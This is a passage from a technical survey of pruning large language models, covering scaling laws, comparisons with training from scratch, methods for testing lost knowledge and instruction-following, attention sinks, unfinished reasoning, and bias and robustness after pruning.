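where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. A network that shrinks during training has no single $N$. Jin and colleagues found that the formula still works if $N$ is the average number of weights over the run.

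Suppose a network starts with 1 billion weights and ends with 200 million, on the schedule that spends 25%, 50% and 25% of the computation on the three stages. Each step costs computation in proportion to the network's current size. If the whole computation would pay for 100,000 steps at full size:

1. The first stage lasts 25,000 steps.
2. During the pruning stage the network averages about half its starting size, so half the computation pays for about 100,000 steps.
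3. In the last stage the network is a fifth of its starting size, so the remaining quarter pays for 125,000 steps.

The run lasts 250,000 steps but uses only as much computation as 100,000 full-size steps, so the network's average size is 40% of its starting size, or 400 million weights. According to the law, the result should match an ordinary 400-million-weight network trained on the same tokens with the same computation. But the finished network has only 200 million non-zero weights, so sparse training halves the final size without increasing the loss.

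The law predicted the loss of 30 runs with an average error of 0.016. Those runs started with 58 to 468 million weights, and a separate comparison with models above 1 billion weights gave the same match. The saving is theoretical so far because the software still multiplied by the zeros. At 80% sparsity, the actual computation could be up to five times the calculated amount.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, studied what happens when there is too little text and training has to repeat it. Their networks were sparse from the start. At intervals, the program removed the smallest weights and activated others at random, so the number of non-zero weights stayed constant while their positions changed. They treat repeated text as worth a smaller amount of new text,

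$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^*$ a constant that is larger when repetition stays useful for longer. It was 4.4 for ordinary networks and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. With 1.3 billion different tokens and 12 passes, the training is worth about 6.6 billion new tokens to an ordinary network and 8.4 billion to the sparse one.

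Loss was lowest at 45% to 50% sparsity. Matching the best ordinary network took the least computation at about 60% sparsity, with 0.68 billion non-zero weights instead of 2.6 billion. Training took roughly an eighth of the computation if only the non-zero weights are counted, or about a third on hardware that also multiplies by zeros. The claims for 13 and 130 billion different tokens are extrapolations, since the largest experiments used 2.6 billion tokens.

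Both laws compare sparse training with ordinary training from scratch. They are evidence for building sparsity into a new model, particularly when data is scarce, but not for or against pruning a trained one.

### Pruning a large model or training a small one

In 2019, Zhuang Liu and colleagues found that small image classifiers trained from scratch often matched structurally pruned ones. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for language models. They trained a randomly initialised network of the same shape as the pruned one on all 250 billion tokens that the pruned one had received in its two stages.

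They conclude that a long training run from scratch catches up with structured pruning but not with scattered pruning. Their results only partly support this. Training from scratch scored 1.8 points higher than Minitron's layer pruning and 1.2 higher than its width pruning, but 1.4 lower than FLAP and 0.6 lower than Sheared LLaMA, which are also structured methods. Scattered pruning beat training from scratch by 0.9 points with Wanda and 1.2 with SparseGPT. Each average score has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and each setting was trained only once, so margins this small could change in a repeat.

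The baseline for scattered pruning was also weak, because it was a sparse network with fixed zeros and random starting weights. Such networks are known to be hard to train, and nobody who wanted a small model would build one. The best ordinary small network trained from scratch scored 67.5%, compared with 68.1% for the best pruned model.

The case for pruning is strongest when a good large model already exists. After half of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was removed by width, the remaining model was retrained on 50 billion tokens and averaged 70.1%. A network of the same shape trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens averaged 68.5%. Meta had trained the original on more than 15 trillion tokens, and the pruned model kept part of the benefit while using a tenth as much new data as the network trained from scratch. Developers can also prune one large model into several smaller ones. *PLaMo 2 Technical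 Report* (2025), which describes a family of Japanese language models, reports that pruning and retraining produced the family's best 8-billion-weight model with much less computation, not counting the training of the larger original.

The computation needed to train the large model is the best argument for training a small one from scratch instead. Training takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations. In the 250-billion-token comparison, training the large model takes 9.6 × 10²¹ operations and retraining the pruned one takes 1.35 × 10²¹, while training the small model from scratch takes 6.75 × 10²¹. If the developer has to train the large model only to prune it, pruning takes 62% more computation for about the same accuracy. If the large model is already available, pruning takes a fifth as much. Training from scratch also gives the developer full control over the data, the vocabulary and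 the shape of the network, and the small model doesn't inherit unwanted knowledge from the large one.

Pruning a large model can lose its advantage over training from scratch when many layers are removed. Layer pruning beat training from scratch by 3.7 points at 50% removed but trailed it by 0.2 points at 81.3%, with 50 billion training tokens for each method. Width pruning was still 5 points ahead at 81.3%.

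A short trial will favour pruning, because its lead is greatest early in training. When the researchers width-pruned the model they had trained themselves, the lead fell from 16.5 points after 10 billion tokens to 0.9 after 250 billion. A fair trial compares the two methods at several training lengths and checks how fast the gap is closing before the full run.

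## Testing what a pruned model still knows and can do

A pruned model can keep almost all of its score on multiple-choice tests and still lose most of its ability to write out answers. Comparisons of pruning methods rely heavily on multiple-choice scores and perplexity, so they can miss this damage. When a pruned model gives a wrong answer, the right answer may be gone, it may still be stored but ranked below another, or the model may have failed to follow the prompt. A few extra tests can usually show which of these happened.

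### When the easy measures hold up

In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen3-4B by 12.5% with a structured version of Wanda and ran several kinds of test.

| Measure | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 17.31 | 18.48 |
| Average of eight multiple-choice tests | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| General-knowledge questions, short written answers | 44.2% | 40.8% |
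| Programming problems | 75.0% | 49.4% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 18.8% |

The first two rows suggest a model in good condition, but it has lost more than three-quarters of its accuracy on school mathematics.

Part of the explanation is how multiple-choice tests work. The usual method computes the probability the model gives each option and picks the option with the highest, so the model doesn't write an answer. Suppose a pruned model continues "The capital of Ireland is" with Belfast at 0.30 and Dublin at 0.25. It answers Belfast when it writes its own answer, but gets the question right when the options are Dublin, Oslo, Lima and Cairo, because Belfast isn't among them.

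A model also has more chances to make a mistake in a long answer. If a problem takes ten steps and all must be right, a drop in the reliability of each step from 98.5% to 84.6% cuts accuracy from 86.1% to 18.8%. This may be why accuracy fell so much less on short answers than on mathematics.

A pruned model can have worse perplexity than another and still score higher on multiple-choice tests. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B by 25%, structured Wanda gave a perplexity of 10.75 and a multiple-choice average of 57.2%. Their own method gave a worse perplexity, 20.55, but a better average, 63.1%.

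### One question in two formats

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, measured the gap between choosing and writing an answer one question at a time. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, and tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages. The procedure was:

1. Give the unpruned model each question twice, once as an open question and once with four options.
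2. Keep only the questions it gets right both times.
3. Give the pruned model the same questions in both formats.
4. Count how many it gets right in both formats, in only one, or in neither.

The study used several languages because a single pruning run damages some far more than others, producing many errors to study. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili.

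On the questions kept in step 2, the pruned model often chose the right option but could no longer write the answer. This happened for 12% of the English questions, 34% of the Russian, 35% of the Arabic, 39% of the Swahili and 50% of the Bengali. Calibrating in all nine languages improved both its multiple-choice and its written answers but left the gap between them almost unchanged.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. A model that had lost an answer completely would still pick the right option a quarter of the time, so for every lucky guess there should be about three questions that it got wrong in both formats. Wen and colleagues found few such questions. Replacing the wrong options with ones that looked more like the right answer also made almost no difference.

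The pattern held in other model families. The share of questions whose answers the pruned model could only recognise was 28.1% for Qwen3-8B, 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini.

### Demoted or erased

An answer has been demoted if the model still gives it a fairly high probability but now gives another a higher one, and erased if no test can recover it. Wen and colleagues measured where the first token of the right answer ranked among the pruned model's 151,936 possible tokens. The median rank was 3.5 when the model could recognise the answer but not write it, and 17 for questions that even the unpruned model had failed.

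An answer ranked third or fourth should turn up if the model makes several attempts with some randomness. On 100 questions per language, pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's top answer from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

Counting a model as correct if any of ten attempts is right is a lenient test. A model that gives the right answer 10% of the time will pass 65% of the time, and a user would not know which attempt to believe. Sampling can show that the model is still able to produce an answer, but not that it is fit for use.

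Recovery also varied by language. When the pruned model's top answer was wrong, ten attempts included the right answer for 59% of Swahili questions but only 12% of Bengali and Telugu questions. The unpruned model had also failed some of these questions.

Adding one solved example to the prompt often narrowed the accuracy gap between the unpruned and pruned models. The gap fell from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili, from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali.

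Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and the smaller models seemed to lose more knowledge. In those models, accuracy fell at least as much on multiple-choice questions as on open-ended ones, which suggests that pruning had erased many answers. In the 8-billion and 14-billion models, multiple-choice accuracy fell by at most 2%. Size explains only part of the difference, since Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B but shows a larger gap between the two kinds of question.

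The experiment is weaker evidence about stored facts than the word "erased" implies, because every question came with a passage to answer it from. The model had to find the answer in the passage rather than remember it, which may be why the right answer stayed near the top of the ranking.

The scoring was also strict, because the scoring program looked for the exact words of the expected answer. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the unpruned model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which was vaguer but true, and it was marked wrong. Some demotions may therefore be changes in wording, and a solved example may help partly by showing what kind of answer the test expects.

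### Which abilities fail first

Three studies reach different conclusions about what pruned models still know and can do. The oldest is *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, in which Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested recall of facts stored in the weights separately from use of information in the prompt. In the main experiments, they used SparseGPT to prune OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. For each task, they measured how much they could prune before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

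| Task | Sparsity tolerated |
|---|---|
| Answering from memory, two question sets | 30% and 40% |
| Answering from a passage that contains the answer, two question sets | 50% and 60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

Recall failed well before in-context learning did. The 70% figure may overstate how well in-context learning survives, though, because a model that has forgotten the true answer has less to override when it accepts a false passage. Smaller unpruned models showed the same pattern, so it seems to come from having fewer weights rather than from pruning itself.

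Salim and colleagues removed attention heads and neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that instruction-following failed first. At 30% pruning, the model's score for obeying explicit instructions had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and it had mostly stopped producing output in a required data format. Knowledge and reasoning scores declined more slowly and were still over half their original values at 50% pruning. Basic language modelling declined last.

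Salim and colleagues also checked how answers to mathematics problems went wrong. A program flagged highly repetitive answers, such as "30 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5" continuing senselessly. It flagged 27% of all answers at 50% pruning, compared with 0.3% before pruning. They conclude that much of the apparent loss of ability is a failure to respond coherently. But repetitive answers made up only about 30% of the failures, so most of the rest were readable but wrong.

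The order in which abilities failed also changed with the calibration data, so instruction-following is not always the first to fail. When the calibration text came from books, accuracy on school mathematics had already fallen to 18.7% at 10% pruning, while the instruction score had fallen only from 0.76 to 0.70.

### Losing the details of a command

*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's Alexa team, tested models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices. A request to dim the bedroom light to 50 has four parts: the operation (set), the device (the bedroom light), the argument (brightness) and the value (50). The prompt lists every device in the home and its current state.

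They pruned four Qwen models, fine-tuned each pruned copy on 50,001 examples and tested it on more than 19,500 requests. At 10% pruning, most of the ordinary (dense) models lost less than 0.6 points. At 50%, the losses were large and uneven:

| Part of the command | Average loss of accuracy at 50% pruning |
|---|---|
| Operation | 21.1 points |
| Device | 24.2 points |
| Argument | 14.5 points |
| Value | 20.7 points |

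The models kept the general form of a command better than its details, though the difference between operation and device is only 3 points. Fine-tuning probably contributed. The same few operations recur in every household, so the models can relearn them from 50,001 examples, but the right device depends on the home described in the prompt.

Heavy pruning also made models reject more requests that they could have carried out. The unpruned Qwen3-4B rejected 7.7% of these requests. At 50% pruning, it rejected 56.2% with one layer-removal method and 80.8% with FLAP. The FLAP model also correctly declined 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have looked almost perfect on a test containing only those.

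The one mixture-of-experts model seemed far more robust. Removing 70% of its experts cut it from 35 billion weights to about 12.5 billion and changed average accuracy by only 0.37 points, which could be chance. However, average accuracy can stay stable even when a model starts failing on requests it used to handle. As pruning increased from none to 90%, 14.1% of individual results on one test set switched between right and wrong at least once. Separate fine-tuning of each copy could explain some of these changes.

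### Do different tests explain the disagreement?

The studies differ in what they pruned, what they did afterwards and how they asked the questions.

| Study | What they removed | Training afterwards | Failed first | Lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Scattered weights | None | Facts from memory | Use of the prompt |
| Salim and colleagues | Heads and neurons | None | Explicit instructions | Multiple-choice knowledge |
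| Zhang, Lange and colleagues | Layers, heads and neurons | 50,001 examples | Devices and values | Operations and arguments |

Test format explains much of the conflict between the first two rows. Jin and colleagues required the model to write the exact answer from memory. Salim and colleagues tested knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions but tested instruction-following with written answers. Given what Wen and colleagues found, this difference in format would make knowledge look more durable even if pruning had damaged both abilities equally.

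Guessing also makes knowledge look more durable than it is on multiple-choice tests. In one of Salim and colleagues' pruned models, average accuracy on science and general-knowledge questions fell from 54.5% to 29.5% at 50% pruning. Guessing among four options gives about 25%, so the model kept 54% of its original score but only about 15% of its lead over guessing.

The conflicting results on whether pruned models can use information in the prompt are harder to explain by format. Jin's models could still read answers from a passage at 50% sparsity, but the smart-home models had trouble picking the right device from a list in the prompt. Finding one device among many similar ones is harder than copying an answer, but the type of pruning may matter as much. Pruning whole heads and layers removes parts that move information from the prompt, while pruning scattered weights leaves every head in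 place.

Separating these explanations would require running all three sets of tests on the same pruned models, which none of the studies did. Engineers have no general order of failure to rely on.

### Attention sinks and few-shot learning

One proposed mechanism links pruning to the loss of few-shot learning, the ability to learn from a few examples in the prompt. An attention head gives each position a share of its attention, and the shares must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when there is nothing useful to copy. Many heads put much of their attention on the first token, which may be only a marker for the start of the text. A token that attracts a large share of attention in this way is called an attention sink.

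Zhang and Papyan (2025) argue in *Low-Rank Is Required for Pruning LLMs* that pruning fails to preserve a low-rank part of the weights, one that acts along only a few directions. Attention sinks depend on this part, and Zhang and Papyan think a model uses the sinks to divide a prompt into segments, such as separate examples.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, set out how this could work. In their simplest model, the task is to average the numbers that come after a separator. For the sequence 1, 3, separator, 6, 8, the answer is 7. A two-layer attention network can compute it as follows:

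1. In the first layer, 6 and 8 attend almost entirely to the separator, which acts as a sink.
2. The layer copies a large value from the separator into a spare coordinate of both numbers. This value is a tag.
3. In the second layer, the last token attends only to tokens with the tag, and the network averages 6 and 8.

Without the tag, the second layer could not distinguish the numbers after the separator from those before it. Averaging all four would give 4.5. In this small network, each matrix that creates or reads the tag acts along a single direction.

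To test the idea in a language model, they compared Wanda and SparseGPT with OATS, a compression method that approximates each weight matrix as

$$W \approx S + UV^\top$$

where $S$ is sparse and $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices that preserve low-rank structure. This takes little space. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $U$ and $V$ with 64 columns each hold about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the original 16.8 million.

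Researchers compressed Phi-3 Medium by 50% using three methods: OATS, Wanda and SparseGPT. In one layer of the OATS model, deleting the low-rank part made the attention sinks disappear. In another layer, the Wanda and SparseGPT models had lost a sink that the original and OATS models both had. The researchers also gave each compressed model between zero and five solved examples before questions from MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. The three models scored about the same with no examples, but the OATS model improved more than the others with more examples, and the SparseGPT model did not improve.

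This suggests that lost sinks caused the failure, but the evidence isn't yet strong. OATS differs from the other methods in more than its effect on sinks, and the few-shot comparison covers only one language model. A more direct experiment would remove only the low-rank part of the heads with sinks, then measure how much examples still help.

Other results limit the claim. Jin's models still learned rules from examples after SparseGPT had removed 60% of their weights, and Wen's model, pruned with Wanda, did much better when given a single example. MMLU also tests stored knowledge, which examples in a prompt can't restore, so it may be a poor measure of few-shot learning after pruning.

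Sok and colleagues found that many attention heads with sinks are expendable. They scored each head by the average share of attention it gave to the first token, then removed heads one at a time. Removing those with high scores hardly changed MMLU accuracy, especially in later layers. Pruning by this score also preserved more mathematical ability than structured Wanda. On Qwen3-4B, though, removing heads and layers this way still reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 86.1% to 31.7%.

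The two findings are compatible. Zhang, Khan and Papyan think that heads use the first token mainly to switch themselves off, and that the tagging mechanism they propose applies to sinks later in the text. Removing a head that contributes almost nothing should do little harm. Damaging the head may be worse than removing it, because a head that can no longer attend to the sink may add unwanted information to the residual stream.

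### Reasoning models that do not stop

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before giving an answer, so they can also fail by not stopping. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several reasoning models with SparseGPT and found that they often kept writing until they reached the limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems that the unpruned version had solved.

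| Result | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Did not finish | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Almost all the extra failures were unfinished responses. At 60% sparsity, 41% of the unfinished responses had already stated the right answer, typically about 2,100 tokens in. At 50% sparsity, raising the token limit to 65,536 let more responses finish but hardly changed accuracy on a set of competition problems.

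To test whether a pruned model could still end its reasoning at the right point, Nguyen and colleagues gave it the unpruned model's reasoning up to where that model had finished. The pruned model assigned the end-of-reasoning marker a probability above 0.92 at 60% sparsity, but only about 0.04 at 70%. Moderate pruning therefore preserves the signal to stop, but the model tends to start looping before it reaches that point. Pruned models were more likely both to start repeating earlier paragraphs and to keep repeating them.

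They then added a vector to the residual stream that pushes the model towards finishing, which improved average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points in every main setting. For a model with 14 billion weights, pruning to 60% sparsity had cut accuracy from 71.9% to 44.0%, and the vector raised it to 47.1%, recovering only 11% of the loss. Further training of the remaining weights recovered much more on programming problems, raising accuracy from 37.6% to 51.8%. Pruned models do fail to stop, but at 60% sparsity they also seem to have lost much of their ability.

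Longer answers can also cancel the time saved by pruning. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that pruning lengthened a model's reasoning on school mathematics from 386 tokens to 799 and lowered its score by only 1.9 points. Even if each token took half the time, the pruned model would finish no sooner. On harder competition problems, its score fell by 14.0 points.

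Calibrating pruning on a model's own reasoning reduces the damage. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025), a 1.5-billion-weight model at 50% sparsity scored 66.4% on mathematics problems when the calibration data included its own reasoning, 49.6% with the problems alone and 35.6% with ordinary web text. *OBC-Prune* also found that its calibration method kept answers closest to their original length. Anyone testing a pruned reasoning model should therefore record answer length in tokens and the share of unfinished answers as well as accuracy.

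### A test sequence

The steps below require the unpruned model, the pruned model and at least 200 questions for each ability that matters. Prompts that test stored facts must not contain the answer.

1. Give the unpruned model each question in open form and with four options, and keep those it gets right both ways. Reword the questions and test it again, to see how many it fails without any pruning.
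2. Give the pruned model the open questions. Sort its answers into right, readable but wrong, repetitive, refused and unfinished, and read a sample by hand to catch true answers in different words.
3. Give it simple instructions that need no knowledge, such as copying a word or replying with a single number.
4. Repeat the failed questions with options, using three different sets of wrong answers. Random guessing would succeed on all three only once in 64 attempts.
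5. Find the rank of the right answer's first token and the probability of the whole answer, then take ten random samples.
6. Add one solved example about an unrelated fact, so that it shows the form of the answer without giving it away.
7. For unfinished answers, search the text for the right answer, then repeat the question with a higher token limit.

The results fall into recognisable patterns:

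| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Readable but wrong, near guessing with options, low rank, no recovery from samples or an example | Answer erased, as far as these tests can detect |
| Readable but wrong, right with options, high rank, right answer among the samples | Answer demoted |
| Repetitive, refused or in the wrong form, simple instructions also fail, right with options | Prompt not followed |
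| Unfinished, with the right answer already in the text | Failure to stop |

If adding an example to the prompt corrects the answer, the cause could be either demotion or a failure to follow the original prompt, so the simple instructions in step 3 are needed to tell them apart. A better prompt or light retraining may recover demoted answers, while a model that fails to follow prompts may need instruction data in its recovery training. If answers appear erased, it is safer to prune less or to supply the facts in the prompt.

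Most pruned models will show a mixture of these patterns, so the useful result is the share of questions in each row. With 200 questions, a measured share of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is too large to distinguish between two pruning methods that differ by only a few points.

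## Testing a pruned model on unusual inputs, bias and safety

A pruned model can get much worse at rare cases while its average score barely changes. Suppose one rare group makes up 1% of the test examples, and pruning cuts accuracy on that group from 90% to 40%. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, a loss most engineers would accept. Ordinary accuracy tests also miss changes in behaviour, such as a new preference for stereotyped answers or a failure to refuse dangerous requests.

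### The images that pruning affects most

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such losses in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of sparsity, gradually removing the smallest weights during training, and another 30 without pruning. Training 30 of each helps separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between training runs.

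For each class of image, they subtracted overall accuracy from the accuracy on that class and tested whether the result differed between pruned and unpruned networks. They counted an individual image as affected if the label that the pruned networks gave it most often differed from the one that the unpruned networks gave it most often. This second test doesn't require knowing the correct label.

The table shows their results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

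| Sparsity | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by only 4 points, but accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

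The evidence for harm from mild pruning is weaker. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance, so 68 is weak evidence. Rounding the weights to 16 bits, which barely changes a network, still gave 58 significant classes and 2,019 affected images. So around 2,000 images are probably so borderline that their most common label can change between any two sets of networks. By that standard, the class results are convincing from 50% sparsity and the image results from 70%.

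Many affected images were also hard to classify, so some of the apparent damage is disagreement about pictures with no clear right answer. In a study, 85 participants judged that 20% of affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. They judged that 44% of affected images needed a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others.

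### Uneven harm to groups of people

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to networks that predict whether a person has blond hair, using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights during training lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%.

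The share of non-blond people whom the networks wrongly labelled blond rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. These are relative increases, and the absolute error rates give a different impression.

| Error | Men, unpruned | Men, pruned | Women, unpruned | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond hair missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

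The 49.5% relative increase is a rise of less than half a percentage point. The rate of missed blond hair rose by 7.7 percentage points for women and 5.3 for men. Pruning affected the groups unevenly, but which group's errors increased more depends on the type of error and on whether the comparison is relative or absolute.

*Bias in pruned vision models* (2023), a later study of the same kind of network and the same photographs, found less harm. It reports networks with under 10% of their weights left that lost no accuracy and showed no substantial increase in bias. Bias rose only at higher sparsity, as the networks' outputs became less certain. Both studies pruned gradually during training, but Hooker's networks had already lost accuracy at 95% sparsity, so differences in how well the sparse networks were trained may explain the conflicting results.

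Many datasets don't record which groups people belong to, so Hooker and colleagues rank images by how much the pruned and unpruned networks disagree about them. Suppose 28 of 30 unpruned networks label a photograph blond, but only 10 of 30 pruned ones do. The counts for "blond" and "not blond" each differ by 18, which gives a score of 36 out of a possible 60. A person then inspects the highest-scoring images, which show rare attributes more often than images in the dataset as a whole.

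Few teams can train 60 networks for an audit. *Compress and Compare* (2024) presents a tool for comparing compressed models that sorts images by how much the error changes between the original and the compressed version. With only one model of each kind, some of the top images will be there by chance, but the list is still a good starting point for inspection.

### Shifted and adversarial inputs

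Shifted inputs differ systematically from the training data, as photographs taken in fog might. Hooker and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Pruning to 90% sparsity reduced accuracy, in relative terms, by about 5% on ordinary photographs, 8% on photographs with altered brightness and 40% on those with shot noise, a kind of speckle. The pruned networks also did worse on a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong.

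In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argue that the pruning method causes this loss, not sparsity itself. They pruned small image classifiers by 50% to 95% with six methods and tested the pruned models on 15 kinds of corruption.

| Method | Training | Robustness compared with no pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train fully, prune once, train a little more | Lower, mostly at high sparsity |
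| Gradual pruning | Prune throughout training | Lower, mostly at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Train, prune, return to early weights, train again, repeat | Moderately higher |
| Learning-rate rewinding | The same, but keep the trained weights and repeat the learning-rate schedule | Moderately higher |
| Edge-popup and biprop | Never train the weights, only choose which random ones to remove | Higher, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy |

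Retraining alone doesn't explain these results, because the fine-tuned networks were also trained after pruning and still lost robustness. The study shows that a very sparse network can be robust, but rewinding is impractical for large language models.

Pruned language models can lose robustness too. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after removing half their weights with Wanda, without retraining.

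| Test | Llama, unpruned | Llama, pruned | Qwen, unpruned | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with adversarially altered wording | 44.2 | 35.0 | 43.2 | 40.6 |
| Invented medical cases | 79.5 | 46.2 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Product reviews | 92.2 | 93.8 | 98.7 | 95.2 |

The medical test has only 100 cases, so chance could explain a fall of 4 points but not one of 33. Llama's small gain on product reviews is typical of the improvements that follow moderate pruning. In the CelebA experiments, 50% sparsity raised accuracy from 94.73% to 94.81%, which is too little to matter.

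Whether pruning is mild therefore depends on the model and on whether it is retrained. Removing half the weights is mild for an image classifier that keeps training during pruning, but it can be heavy for a language model that gets no retraining.

### Stereotyped answers

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, pruned three instruction-tuned models, with 3.8 to 9 billion weights, to 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity. They chose which weights to remove by Wanda, by magnitude or at random, and did not retrain the models. They then tested each version five times on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias test.

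Each question describes people without giving enough information to answer it. For example, it might mention an old man and a young man at a bus stop and ask which of them is forgetful. The right answer is always "unknown", and one of the two wrong answers fits a stereotype. A model that guesses at random will choose the stereotyped answer a third of the time.

Testing three models on five kinds of stereotype, with three pruning methods at four levels of sparsity, gives 180 comparisons with the unpruned models. The share of stereotyped answers changed significantly in 141 of them (78%). That count exaggerates the effect of pruning on bias, because 60 of the comparisons involve random pruning, which soon reduces a model to guessing. The count also includes decreases, such as the drop in Mistral's stereotyped answers about age from 44.6% to 32.6% after random pruning to 50% sparsity.

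The number of questions that went from unbiased to biased is more informative. Rath and Maliakkal counted a question as unbiased if none of the original model's five answers was stereotyped, and as newly biased if at least one of the pruned model's answers was. The results for Wanda were:

| Model | Unbiased questions before pruning | 10% sparsity | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11,564 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 58.8% |
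| Mistral 7B | 8,632 | 0.8% | 6.7% | 41.1% | 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10,393 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 47.8% |

One stereotyped answer in five is a low threshold. A model that gave such answers only 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, would still cross it on 23% of questions. Rath and Maliakkal also report no figures for questions that went from biased to unbiased. They compare their 47–59% with a study of rounded models in which up to 21% of responses changed, but the 21% includes changes in both directions.

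### Does perplexity give false reassurance?

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that perplexity gives "false assurance" that a pruned model behaves like the original. Their results for Wanda can be used to test this conclusion.

| Model | Sparsity | Perplexity | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 8.94 | 6.5% |
| | 50% | 13.10 | 6.5% |
| | 70% | 67.71 | 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 4.37 | 28.2% |
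| | 50% | 4.52 | 51.9% |
| | 70% | 7.12 | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0% | 4.44 | 14.9% |
| | 50% | 5.66 | 14.4% |
| | 70% | 19.40 | 38.1% |

Mistral at 50% sparsity shows that good perplexity can't rule out new bias, since its perplexity rose by only 3.5% while its stereotyped answers nearly doubled. The other two models showed the reverse at 50%, with perplexity up by 47% and 28% and almost no change in bias. At 70%, perplexity rose by at least 63% in all three models, a clear warning that pruning had damaged them. Mistral at 50% is the one clear case, so these results don't show that such cases are common.

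The same caution applies to their claim that Wanda causes more bias than cruder methods. This was true of Mistral at 50% sparsity, but in Phi-3.5-mini, magnitude pruning produced stereotyped answers 32% to 35% of the time in every category, compared with 9% to 22% for Wanda.

A rise in stereotyped answers can also come from guessing. At 70% sparsity, Gemma gave the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7%, which leaves 33.1% for the opposite answer. It no longer reliably answered "unknown" when the question lacked the necessary information, but it didn't favour the stereotype. Mistral did favour it, with 40.5% stereotyped answers and 33.0% opposite ones.

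### Pruning, quantisation and distillation compared

UniComp, a framework by von Rad and colleagues, compares pruning with quantisation (rounding weights to fewer bits) and distillation, and covers 30 datasets on reliability. The scores below are percentages of the original model's score, so a figure above 100 is an improvement. AWQ and GPTQ are quantisation methods that round weights to 4 bits. Only the distilled models, Minitron and Low-Rank Clone, had substantial further training.

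| Model | Method | Truthfulness | Safety | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wanda, 50% | 89 | 101 | 85 | 84 | 95 |
| | SparseGPT, 50% | 92 | 101 | 71 | 93 | 82 |
| | AWQ | 91 | 98 | 68 | 99 | 96 |
| | GPTQ | 93 | 84 | 77 | 97 | 92 |
| | Minitron, width | 54 | 84 | 75 | 79 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wanda, 50% | 94 | 77 | 58 | 97 | 108 |
| | SparseGPT, 50% | 97 | 78 | 67 | 96 | 105 |
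| | AWQ | 93 | 93 | 103 | 102 | 102 |
| | GPTQ | 94 | 87 | 72 | 103 | 94 |
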